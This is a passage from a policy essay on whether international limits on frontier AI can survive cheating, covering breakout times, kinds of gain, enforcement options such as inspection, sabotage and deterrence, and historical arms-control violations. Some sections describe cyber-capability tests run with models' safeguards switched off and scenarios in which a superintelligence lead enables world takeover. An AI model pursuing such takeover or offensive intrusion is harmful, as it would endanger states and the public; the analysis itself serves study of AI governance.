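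There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to a covert project. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion. Anthropic also has an enormous supply of chips, while a covert project with the same AI assistants would have far fewer on which to run them and test their ideas.

### How much computing power the cheater has

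*AI 2040* estimates that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of a leading developer's computing power before the deal, and that a tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the same relation holds for the work leading up to an intelligence explosion, a project with a thirtieth of the leader's computing power would progress about 11 times more slowly, and one with a third would progress about 2.2 times more slowly. The table gives the resulting breakout times.

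| Work left at the leader's pace | With one-thirtieth of the leader's computing power | With one-third |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 11 years | 2.2 years |
| Three months | 2.7 years | 6.5 months |

This helps answer a reader of the scenario who wondered why its covert project would need more than ten years to do what the leading companies were about to do in one. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a country hiding 1.5 per cent of its computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Both estimates rest on the same team's assumptions, so they are not independent, and leaks of better methods could shorten the times considerably.

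The table also shows why the date of signing matters so much. In a comment under *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the team says that covert projects are much more worrying if the deal starts once AI can automate coding. In their model, starting a year before that point looks very good, and starting even earlier looks better.

### Four shapes of gain

In practice, a cheater's gain may grow in several ways, and how much the cheater benefits from the months before others respond depends on which. The term "breakout time" implies a sudden jump, in which the cheater has nothing until a certain day and everything afterwards.

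A **proportional** gain grows in proportion to the length of the breach. If a covert project makes somewhat better medicines or weapons designs every month, a 15-month breach yields five times as much as a three-month one. Inspectors can therefore halve the loss by detecting the breach in half the time. This is the easiest kind of cheating to tolerate, and it resembles the trade cases in which a victim loses some sales and then retaliates.

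A **threshold** gain is close to nothing until the model becomes good enough for some task, and then it is large. Recent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how abrupt the change can be. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), three OpenAI models tried to break into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, which had strong security controls and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, of which there were 11 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026); an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

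The conditions favoured the attackers. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result does not mean that a member of the public could use either model to break into a real company. But a government running a covert project could switch off its own model's safeguards, so that condition is realistic for a cheater. The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation, since a rival state would presumably be watching its most important networks.

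A model's success rate can jump sharply without a sharp jump in its ability. If an attack requires 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time, the whole attack works about 1 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it works 82 per cent of the time. A covert project could therefore improve steadily for months while its attacks still almost always failed, then become dangerous after one more modest improvement. A rival could not safely conclude from an informant's last report of poor results that the project was far from that point.

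A **compounding** gain grows on itself. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. If the two began at the same size, the American economy would be nine times as large after ten years. It would be only about a third larger after 15 months, so a rival that acted then would have lost little. But if AI research doubled a cheater's relative lead every three months, the lead would grow eightfold in nine months and 32-fold in 15. Most of the damage would come in the last few months, so acting even one month sooner would help a rival a great deal.

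A gain is **decisive and permanent** if it lets the cheater dominate its rival and prevent any recovery. A compliant party can respond to the other three kinds after the fact, at least in part. After this kind of gain, a response that comes a week late helps no more than one that comes ten years late. A short breach therefore carries almost as large an expected loss as a long one, provided it lasts to the point of no return.

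### The argument that a short lead could become permanent

Many people who think cheating would be catastrophic have this last kind of gain in mind. They expect whoever first automates AI research to build a growing lead over everyone else.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive research labour has become. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. She starts from METR's estimate that the overall pace of progress has doubled. Part of that progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not accelerated, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps two to three after allowing for uncertainty. Software progress depends on both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour productivity must have risen by the square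 of that factor, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

If better AI makes researchers faster still, each advance brings the next one sooner. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that a company that aligned such systems would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, and that some of its options would effectively amount to taking over the world. On this view, a lead of a few months would be enough to make such a takeover possible.

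Cotra's assumptions also imply that a shortage of computing power would slow a covert project. If labour and computing power matter equally, the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Suppose a covert project has as many researchers as a leading company, each made ten times as productive by AI, but only a thirtieth of the computing power for experiments. It would advance about 58 per cent as fast as a fully equipped company without AI help. AI would therefore make up for much of the shortage of chips, which weakens the case for relying on chip controls alone. But a rival that had kept both its chips and its AI assistants would advance more than five times as fast as the covert project.

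The figure of ten is very uncertain, as Cotra says, and it comes from progress on tasks with clear answers. A world-changing lead would also require progress on tasks whose results are slow or hard to judge.

### The argument that power takes longer to build

To dominate another state, a state would need factories, trained forces and organisations that have learned to use the new technology, as well as a capable AI model. Even if an AI designed a superior drone in an afternoon, the state would still have to build a production line, make thousands of drones and teach an army to use them. Much of that would be easier to see than a hidden data centre.

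Economists who expect AI to leave growth near its usual rate also have little reason to fear a lead of a few months. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that mainstream economists expect growth of about 3 per cent a year to continue, though it predicts that superhuman AI will bring explosive growth. Even if a cheater's economy grew by 10 per cent a year and its rival's by 3, the cheater would need more than ten years to double its size relative to its rival.

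Nuclear weapons also limit what a cheater could gain. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with a huge economic and military lead from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It would have to destroy all the rival's weapons in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them, and it could not test either plan realistically beforehand. The rival could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. This makes a decisive and permanent loss much less likely for a nuclear power, but it does not protect countries without nuclear weapons or prevent a cheater from gaining great influence short of conquest.

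Two things weaken the argument from slow factories. First, a model that breaks into computer networks doesn't need a factory. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest successful run took five hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing power. Second, in a world already full of robots and permitted data centres, a cheater with a more capable AI might be able to take control of part of the existing industry instead of building its own.

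What leaders believe may matter as much as who is right. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, distinguishes the real strategic situation from the one decision-makers perceive. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to achieve a disarming first strike may attack to prevent it. An AI limit can therefore fail to protect a country even when a covert project would not have succeeded.

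A lead of a few months seems enough to do serious harm through software, but probably not enough for one nuclear power to subdue another. That judgement would have to change if a covert project could reach a superintelligence far beyond human experts in that time. People do not know how to overcome the obstacles Fearon describes, but no one can show in advance that a much more capable mind could not.

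### Why permitted capabilities protect the compliant party

A breach of a given size is less dangerous when both sides keep a lot of capable AI. Suppose a cheater spends 58 days training a 10^27 FLOP model on 500,000 hidden chips. A rival that has 15 million lawful chips and knows the methods has enough computing power to do the same run in about two days. If an agreement had left the rival with only 50,000 chips, the run would take 19 months.

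The AI that an agreement permits also helps a country withstand an attack. If both sides already have models that can find flaws in software, each can repair most of its own networks before a slightly better model appears. A cheater gains no surprise by crossing a threshold that the compliant party has already crossed, and only a brief advantage by crossing one that the compliant party can cross soon afterwards.

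The high permitted level that provides this protection also shortens the breakout time. The pause modelled on the Iran deal keeps capabilities low so that a cheater has far to go, while *AI 2040* lets them rise so that a cheater gains little by going further. An agreement that pursued both aims would need to permit systems that are useful for defence without doing much to speed up AI research, but the same coding and reasoning skills serve both purposes.

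A complete shutdown is the extreme case. If governments dismantled the chip industry and most existing chips, a covert project with 100,000 chips might spend ten years improving its methods and emerge as the only power with advanced AI. Under *AI 2040*'s terms, the same project would hardly matter. Supporters of a shutdown reply that most of the chips would wear out after about five years, and that a state using secret AI to build robots or drones would be easy to notice in a world that had given up advanced chips. Both replies have some force, but the first depends on the cheater being unable to replace its chips, and the second on it needing an industry before it could do harm.

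### When the objection holds

If breakout takes longer than detection and response together, the objection fails for threshold and decisive gains, because the response stops the cheater before it has anything it can use. The objection also fails for proportional gains, unless detection takes so many years that small advantages add up to a large one. Compounding gains leave less room for error, since a government that misjudges the delay by a few months may face a lead several times larger than it expected.

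If breakout is faster than detection, whether the objection holds depends on what the cheater gains. A threshold gain supports the objection only if the compliant party can neither defend against the new capability nor soon acquire it. A compounding gain supports it when the compliant party cannot catch up after discovering the cheating. A decisive and permanent gain always supports it, even if the cheater is later punished.

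With a combined delay of 15 months, three of the four cases in the table of breakout times pass the test. A covert project with a thirtieth of the leader's computing power needs 11 years to break out if a year's work remains and 2.7 years if three months' work remains. A project with a third of the leader's computing power needs 2.2 years if a year's work remains, but only six and a half months if three months' work remains, so that last case fails the test. The objection is therefore weak against a limit that takes effect early and accounts for most chips, but strong against one that governments sign when AI is close to automating its own development and large numbers of chips are already missing.

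## What the compliant side can do once cheating is found

The compliant side may fail to respond to cheating, or its response may change nothing. The test of breakout speed leaves out both possibilities because it considers only how long a response takes. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1961 that even a high chance of discovery will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

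A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960), he had listed four kinds of reaction: world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, and measures that go further. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's doubts about most of them. He thought world opinion forgot too quickly to matter much and expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also thought restoring the military situation would not deter much, because the cheater could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even".

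That reasoning is sound only if the cheater places little value on the agreement. The earlier repeated game assumed a purely restorative response, which deterred a state with *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 as long as discovery took no more than six periods. A state that only pretended to want the deal has less to lose. If its *R* is 1.2, it gains by cheating even if discovery takes a single period. If the response also reduces the cheater's payoff by a further 2 in every later period, the first state will comply when discovery takes no more than ten periods, and the second when it takes no more than four.

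Iklé therefore put more faith in punishment, but he warned that it requires a "double sacrifice" from the injured country, which has to spend more on defence and risk fiercer military competition.

Leaders of democracies may prefer to doubt the evidence of cheating. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican critic of arms control, updated Iklé's explanation in an article that an adviser sent to President Reagan. The article is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Unless the violator confesses, politicians may expect the public to doubt their evidence, and many have staked their reputations on the agreement. A leader who declares a violation also has to propose a more expensive and frightening policy. Stanley Baldwin admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him quiet about German breaches of Versailles. Leaders can also hope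 that more talks will help, and each ally can point to the reluctance of the others.

Wallop says less about the opponents of arms control who, as Roberts notes, treat every allegation of cheating as proof that treaties are foolish. Daley would have the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, which would leave less room for politics on either side.

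### From inspection to force

The mildest response is a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI draft, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. Inspectors could be inside about a week after the complaint.

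But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. A veto would be suspicious, but the other side would still not know what was in the building. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the training cap for thirty days without waiting for the Council, but a lower cap restrains only the states that still obey it.

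The compliant party could instead match the breach by resuming its own development. This might take weeks if it has kept its chips and researchers, or years if it has not. It may also not want to match the breach. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and Roberts points out that it would not answer a Russian breach of the biological weapons treaty by building a new arsenal. A government that signed an AI limit because it feared superintelligence would be in a similar position, since matching would create a second project of the kind it feared.

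Sanctions take months to organise and usually longer to hurt. They also need a coalition, and states not threatened by a breach have little reason to join. Roberts found that Middle Eastern countries took little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and that East Asian countries took little interest in Iraq's. A covert AI project might alarm more governments, but only if they believed it endangered them too. Daley suggests that the parties suspend access to each other's markets, which two large trading partners could do without anyone else's help.

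The compliant side can start cutting off the cheater's chip supply at once, but the cheater would keep the chips it already has. A project with 500,000 hidden chips could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days, so an embargo would hardly affect it. An embargo would matter more to a small project that needed years of growth, unless its government could make the chips at home.

Sabotage can be faster if the saboteur already has access to the project's computers. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Yet both countries thought it necessary to bomb Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so the sabotage had at most delayed Iran's nuclear program.

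Force is the most severe response, and one of the quickest if the military has prepared. The American strikes on Iran in 2025 came nine days after the Israeli ones began. The MIRI draft would allow states to seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, and its parties would promise not to retaliate. A state that had just broken the agreement's main promise might well break the promise not to retaliate too. Scher and colleagues cite the attacks on Iran and the 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents, but neither country could have retaliated with nuclear weapons because neither had any.

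Several of these responses lose most of their value once the cheater has finished its model. Bombing a data centre does not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Daley writes that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, their finding is informative but comes too late to be a warning.

### Ambiguous evidence and false alarms

Even good intelligence may not settle whether a country has cheated. In 1980 the United States saw the Soviet Union practise reloading its missile silos, which took a few days. One senator thought this violated a ban on "rapid" reloading and another did not. The senators had the same facts, but the two countries had never agreed on what "rapid" meant. An AI limit would lead to similar disputes over what counts as a single training run or as forbidden research.

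*Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* uses a simple model to explain why better verification may not make the evidence any clearer. People have more reason to trust an alarm from a reliable system, but such a system also deters cheating, which gives them more reason to think the accused is innocent.

Suppose 40 per cent of states cheat under a weak system, which catches 30 per cent of cheaters and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest states. About 67 per cent of its alarms are correct. A better system catches 80 per cent of cheaters and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of honest states, so only 5 per cent of states cheat. The share of states that cheat undetected falls from 28 per cent to 1 per cent, and false alarms become slightly rarer, but only 46 per cent of alarms are now correct.

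Whether 46 per cent is enough depends on the response. Let *v* be the probability that an accusation is true, *L* the harm of ignoring a real breach, and *W* the harm of acting against an innocent state. Acting is better if *v* exceeds

*W* / (*W* + *L*).

If *L* is 10 and a needless inspection does harm of 0.5, an inspection is worthwhile when the accusation is at least 5 per cent likely to be true. If a mistaken air strike does harm of 20, a strike is worthwhile only when that likelihood is at least 67 per cent. A government should therefore inspect but not bomb if an alarm is 46 per cent likely to be right. This is the main argument for a graduated response. It also makes the veto over inspections in the MIRI draft a serious flaw, because without inspections a government may have to choose between force and doing nothing.

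False accusations also make later ones less credible. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. According to Roberts, many concluded they could not rely on American evidence. He adds that arguing about the evidence is often more convenient for allies than acting on it.

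### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang would rely on the threat of sabotage whether or not there is a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to wreck the attempt, starting with covert methods such as corrupting training runs or making chips fail more often. If these fail, rivals can turn to more open attacks and eventually to strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to deter states from making the attempt.

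The proposal seems to avoid the realist objection because it doesn't depend on a promise that anyone could break. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that deterrence requires clear red lines that others can monitor, and the ability and will to carry out the threat. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* doubts that the proposal meets these conditions. It finds the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor, and questions whether sabotage could stop a project.

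A saboteur may need better information than an inspector. An audit could establish that 300,000 chips were missing, which would be enough to accuse a state of cheating, but a saboteur would also have to know where the chips were. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that the projects' security would also have to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but poor enough to let in foreign governments. A secret project expecting sabotage would presumably try to keep everyone out.

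Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang partly accept the need for inspection. They argue that the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so states would not have to rely on spies alone. They also suggest joint off-switches. With these additions, MAIM looks more like a way to enforce a verified agreement than an alternative to one.

Its supporters reply that much of the system already exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects, and that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive", but the article calls such threats self-defence. But preparations that nobody announces are a poor deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses that the important decision-makers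 have to believe in the threat beforehand, and that there may always be someone who has not heard of it. It expects the arrangement to be temporary because better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier. It grants that deterrence could buy time for safety research, and that an unrestrained race also risks escalation.

### How hard frightened leaders would enforce a limit

MIRI's researchers think that leaders who believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would do almost anything to stop a rival from building it. One MIRI researcher says the members of the agreement would tell other states to accept monitoring or have their AI infrastructure destroyed, even if a threatened state might treat that as grounds for war. If the existing inspections were not convincing, governments would spend billions on better ones. Scher and colleagues include the threat to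 destroy infrastructure in their draft agreement because they think a threat deters better when everyone understands it.

Gan's model seems to conflict with MIRI's argument because its countries can respond to cheating only by racing, so a government that dreads a race may tolerate cheating rather than resume development. Fear makes matching a breach less attractive but sabotage and force more attractive, so MIRI's argument depends on those options working.

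Enforcement also depends on which side fears advanced AI. It is most necessary when the compliant party is afraid and the cheater is not, but the cheater may then regard the threat of war as a bluff, because it would not start a war over such a project itself. If neither party is afraid, the compliant one still has ordinary reasons to resent the breach but much less reason to risk war. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist today. If belief in the danger did become strong enough to produce a treaty, it would also have to last through changes of government and years without a disaster.

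Strong fear also makes false alarms more dangerous. A leader who thinks a breach might end humanity could put *L* at 100 instead of 10. An air strike with *W* = 20 then requires only a 17 per cent chance that the accusation is true. That leader would bomb after the alarm described above, even though the accused state had only a 46 per cent chance of being guilty.

### When the cheater can hit back

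The cheater's new capability might deter a response. A state with a model that can break into well-protected networks could threaten its rival's banks and power grid if anyone attacked its data centres. It could also use the model to find intruders in its own systems. A response is fairly safe early in a covert project, when the evidence is weak, but may be much more dangerous by the time the evidence is conclusive.

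To make such a threat, the cheater has to reveal roughly what it can do, which confirms the breach and gives the other side reason to start repairing its networks. If the other side has nuclear weapons, a crippling attack would also risk nuclear retaliation. The threat is therefore more likely to discourage an air strike than to force a surrender. That may be enough, since the cheater only needs time to keep going.

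### Hedges against a breach

A compliant party can also prepare so that it loses less from a breach. One hedge is a supervised research reserve. The MIRI researcher discusses a project that international authorities would run with only as many chips as they think a cheater could hide. It would show what a covert project might have achieved and keep some experts in practice. But it would also create some of the dangerous AI the agreement was meant to prevent, along with model weights that someone could steal, and he has mixed feelings about it. If one country ran the reserve alone, it would look just like a covert project. If the rivals ran it together, a cheater could use its discoveries at home.

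Stored chips would let the compliant party restart quickly. A million H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days, once the party had connected them and assembled a team. They would cost about $30 billion and become outdated while they sat idle. Inspectors could seal the buildings so that nobody could use the chips unnoticed. Still, each side would have to allow its rival a similar stockpile, which would shorten the breakout time for both. In a crisis, each might break its seals for fear that the other was about to do so.

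Strong defences are the hedge least likely to alarm a rival. They include repairing software, keeping backups, stockpiling medicines and making military communications harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a resilience strategy inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* likewise prefers restraint, mutual assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Both give advice for an AI race, but resilience would also help a country whose rival had cheated on a limit.

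Scher and colleagues think that defences would not be enough against superintelligence. Some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources to carry out than to stop, and where defence eventually wins, attackers may still have the advantage for a while. The best tools for finding flaws in a country's own software may be models that the agreement forbids. If a government tried to protect everything at once, a rival could also suspect that it was preparing to cheat and expected retaliation.

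Finally, the agreement could include a right to match. If one party trained a model above the cap, the injured party could train one of the same size without ending the deal. The right requires nothing of either party until someone uses it, and using it is less drastic than returning to an unrestricted race. But it is hard to decide when the right applies. If both parties have to agree that a breach has occurred, the cheater can block the finding, but if either can decide alone, a government that wants a larger model can invent a breach. A right to match is also purely restorative, so it has the weakness Iklé identified. Letting the injured party go further than the cheater did would make it a punishment, but would also produce even more of the AI that the agreement was meant to prevent.

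## Past cheating on arms control agreements and what it gained

States have broken arms control agreements often enough to give some idea of how long a breach stays hidden and what the cheater gains. For each of the eight cases below, this section describes what the agreement banned, how long the breach stayed hidden, how it came to light, what the cheater gained, and how the other parties responded.

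### Germany under the Versailles Treaty

The peace treaty of 1919 cut the German army from more than five million men to 100,000 and banned aircraft, armoured vehicles, heavy artillery, submarines and chemical weapons. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies notes that Allied inspectors were to oversee the destruction of weapons and the conversion of arms factories to civilian work. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), an archival history written for the American government, records that they had visited nearly 7,000 factories by 1924. The inspectors found about twice as many arms plants as the German authorities had reported.

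The German army evaded the Treaty of Versailles. It trained extra men for short periods, kept hidden arms depots and moved forbidden work abroad, including gas and aircraft projects in Soviet Russia. The arms maker Krupp set up a dummy company in the Netherlands to design submarines. In 1931 a British military attaché reported on an anti-tank gun that was almost complete but had a wooden barrel. He thought that if the army had secretly made and stored real barrels, it could equip every unit with working guns in a few hours.

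Much of Germany's cheating was an open secret. By June 1925, New Zealanders could read the inspectors' charges of concealment in the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). The inspectors left Germany in 1927, and six years later, according to the news story *Germany's Obligations*, a Belgian senator published parts of their confidential report. In the meantime, foreign officers kept finding evidence of breaches in newspapers, trade catalogues and even the German defence ministry's telephone directory, which listed a section for the banned general staff.

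Before Hitler came to power, the cheating produced little usable force. In 1931 the German army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft, and in March 1933 it had enough ammunition for only fourteen days of war with Poland. The cheating did more to shorten Germany's breakout time. Submarines built in Finland and Spain to German designs became the models for the boats that Germany began producing in 1935, and aircraft production rose from about 30 a month in 1933 to 425 in 1936.

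The other powers had plenty of warning that Germany was rearming. In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier of evidence and asked for comments. The British War Office agreed with about 90 per cent of it, but the Foreign Office put off answering because it hoped to save a disarmament conference in Geneva. In January 1934 the Foreign Office warned France that taking the matter to the League of Nations would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France gave way. Hitler openly renounced the military limits in March 1935, 19 months after France sent the dossier.

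Many British officials thought the treaty unfair, and its main penalty, the occupation of German territory, seemed out of proportion to the breaches. Some of the evidence also came from secret sources that Britain did not want to use in public. Exaggerated estimates of German strength further discouraged a response. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, but this figure included Nazi paramilitaries, and the army itself probably had fewer than 215,000. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936, French leaders did not realise how much stronger their own army was. A state that cheats may therefore deter a response because others believe it is already stronger than it is.

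### Warship limits between the wars

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battle fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan to a ratio of 5:5:3, according to the U.S. Navy, with smaller shares for France and Italy. It also capped the size of individual ships. It provided for no inspectors, so each navy relied on its attachés and the others' good faith.

Several signatories of the interwar naval treaties built ships over the limits. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, cite historians who found that one Japanese and one Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent heavier than announced. Two American aircraft carriers, the Lexington and the Saratoga, displaced nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000, although the US Navy relied on a disputed clause that allowed 3,000 tons of extra protection. Downs and colleagues also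 list the Japanese battleship Yamato, which was 95 per cent heavier than announced. But Japan began building it in November 1937, after leaving the treaty system, so the ship is better evidence of secrecy after withdrawal than of cheating.

Some breaches were discovered by accident. The Italian cruiser Gorizia put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, where the British dockyard found that she was overweight. Others were obvious. In Nuremberg testimony reproduced on the Battleship Bismarck Website, the German admiral Erich Raeder agreed that any foreign expert who sighted two of his planned ships would know that they had grown from 10,000 tons to 26,000. Yet the United States missed most of Japan's violations, according to a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, and domestic politics kept it from responding to those it suspected.

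In the concluding volume of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study, Burns and Urquidi judged that the signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties. The later research on tonnage shows that this was too generous. Their account of a suspected breach that seems never to have happened is more convincing. American officials believed Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands, which it would not let foreign naval observers visit. Japanese records did not support this belief, but the suspicion helped persuade Americans that Japan would not honour any treaty.

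A cruiser a fifth over the limit could carry more armour or fuel, but it did not change which navy was stronger. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, argues that extensive cheating did not make the treaties a failure. Without them, Japan would probably have built well beyond three-fifths of American battleship strength, so a limit that was often broken may have served the United States better than none.

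The London treaty of 1936 also let its signatories build ships beyond its limits if an outside power did so. After Japan refused to say what it was building, Britain, France and the United States raised their limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons in 1938. They did not have to hurry, because a battleship took about four years to build.

### Soviet germ weapons and a radar in Siberia

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of germ weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its programme as it signed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that five military facilities and nearly 50 civilian institutes and plants took part. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat,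 which claimed to be a pharmaceutical organisation.

The first strong clue of Soviet cheating came in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts disagreed about whether to believe them. A reliable account came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of Biopreparat's four major institutes according to the University of Maryland (2019), defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for more than 14 years. The Soviet Union had spent much of that time making false accusations against the United States, as the historian Milton Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives in 2014.

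*Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001) recounts that American and British leaders confronted Mikhail Gorbachev over Pasechnik's revelations about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) reports that neither government ever obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded. The Soviet Union gained weapons that could have killed a great many people, but little political advantage, because it could not openly threaten anyone with weapons it denied having.

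A large radar was much harder to hide. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because one deep inland could help guide a national missile defence. In 1983 an American satellite revealed one being built deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, a few years after work had begun. The Soviet Union claimed it was for tracking spacecraft. The United States called it a violation and eventually said it would not conclude a new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union corrected the violation. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and agreed to demolish the radar, which had never operated. Its planners seem to have chosen the site mainly because building further north would have cost more.

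### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from making nuclear weapons and requires them to accept inspections of their nuclear material. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. One of its methods used large electromagnets, an American technique from the 1940s that Iraqi scientists could study in published work. International inspectors regularly visited the main nuclear site, at Tuwaitha, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, while secret work went on in other buildings there.

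Iraq's uranium enrichment programme remained largely hidden for about nine years, and its full extent emerged only because Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with much wider powers. In June 1991 the inspectors photographed lorries carrying away electromagnetic enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq had made less than a kilogram of enriched uranium with this method, none of it weapons-grade, and had no bomb.

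After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also prepared to turn the highly enriched fuel from its research reactors, which inspectors had been checking, into a single bomb within months. The war interrupted this work. The fuel Iraq held legally offered a faster route to a bomb than the equipment it had spent years hiding.

North Korea joined the same treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors check its declarations until 1992. Laboratory analysis of their samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States considered bombing the Yongbyon nuclear complex in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, so it negotiated a freeze on plutonium production in return for fuel and new reactors. North Korea kept the freeze at Yongbyon while secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the United States confronted it over this in 2002. North Korea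 announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear device in October 2006, 14 years after other governments learned that its plutonium declaration was false.

### Russia's 9M729 missile and Syria's chemical weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. American officials say that Russia started testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s and disguised the tests by dividing them into two kinds. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, as the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, these tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

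The United States privately raised Russia's suspected breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2013, accused Russia publicly a year later and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the breach throughout. By 2019 it reportedly had about 100 of the disputed missiles. They were useful because mobile launchers on land are hard to find, but Russia already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

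Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but kept part of its programme. From 2014, inspectors found gaps in its declaration, and in April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days later, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after another chemical attack. The chemical attacks terrorised civilians and may have helped the government take some districts, but Russian air power and allied troops did far more to keep it in control. The agreement still removed most of a large arsenal, even though Syria broke it.

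### The cases compared

| Case | What was banned | Time hidden | How it came to light | Cheater's gain | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1919–35 | A large army, tanks, aircraft, submarines, gas | Varied; much of it was known by the mid-1920s | Inspectors, attachés, newspapers | Little force before 1933, but a faster build-up later | Protests, but no sanctions after 1933 |
| Warships, 1922–36 | Ships above set sizes and fleet totals | Varied; the US missed most Japanese breaches | Sightings, a dockyard repair | Somewhat stronger ships | Very little |
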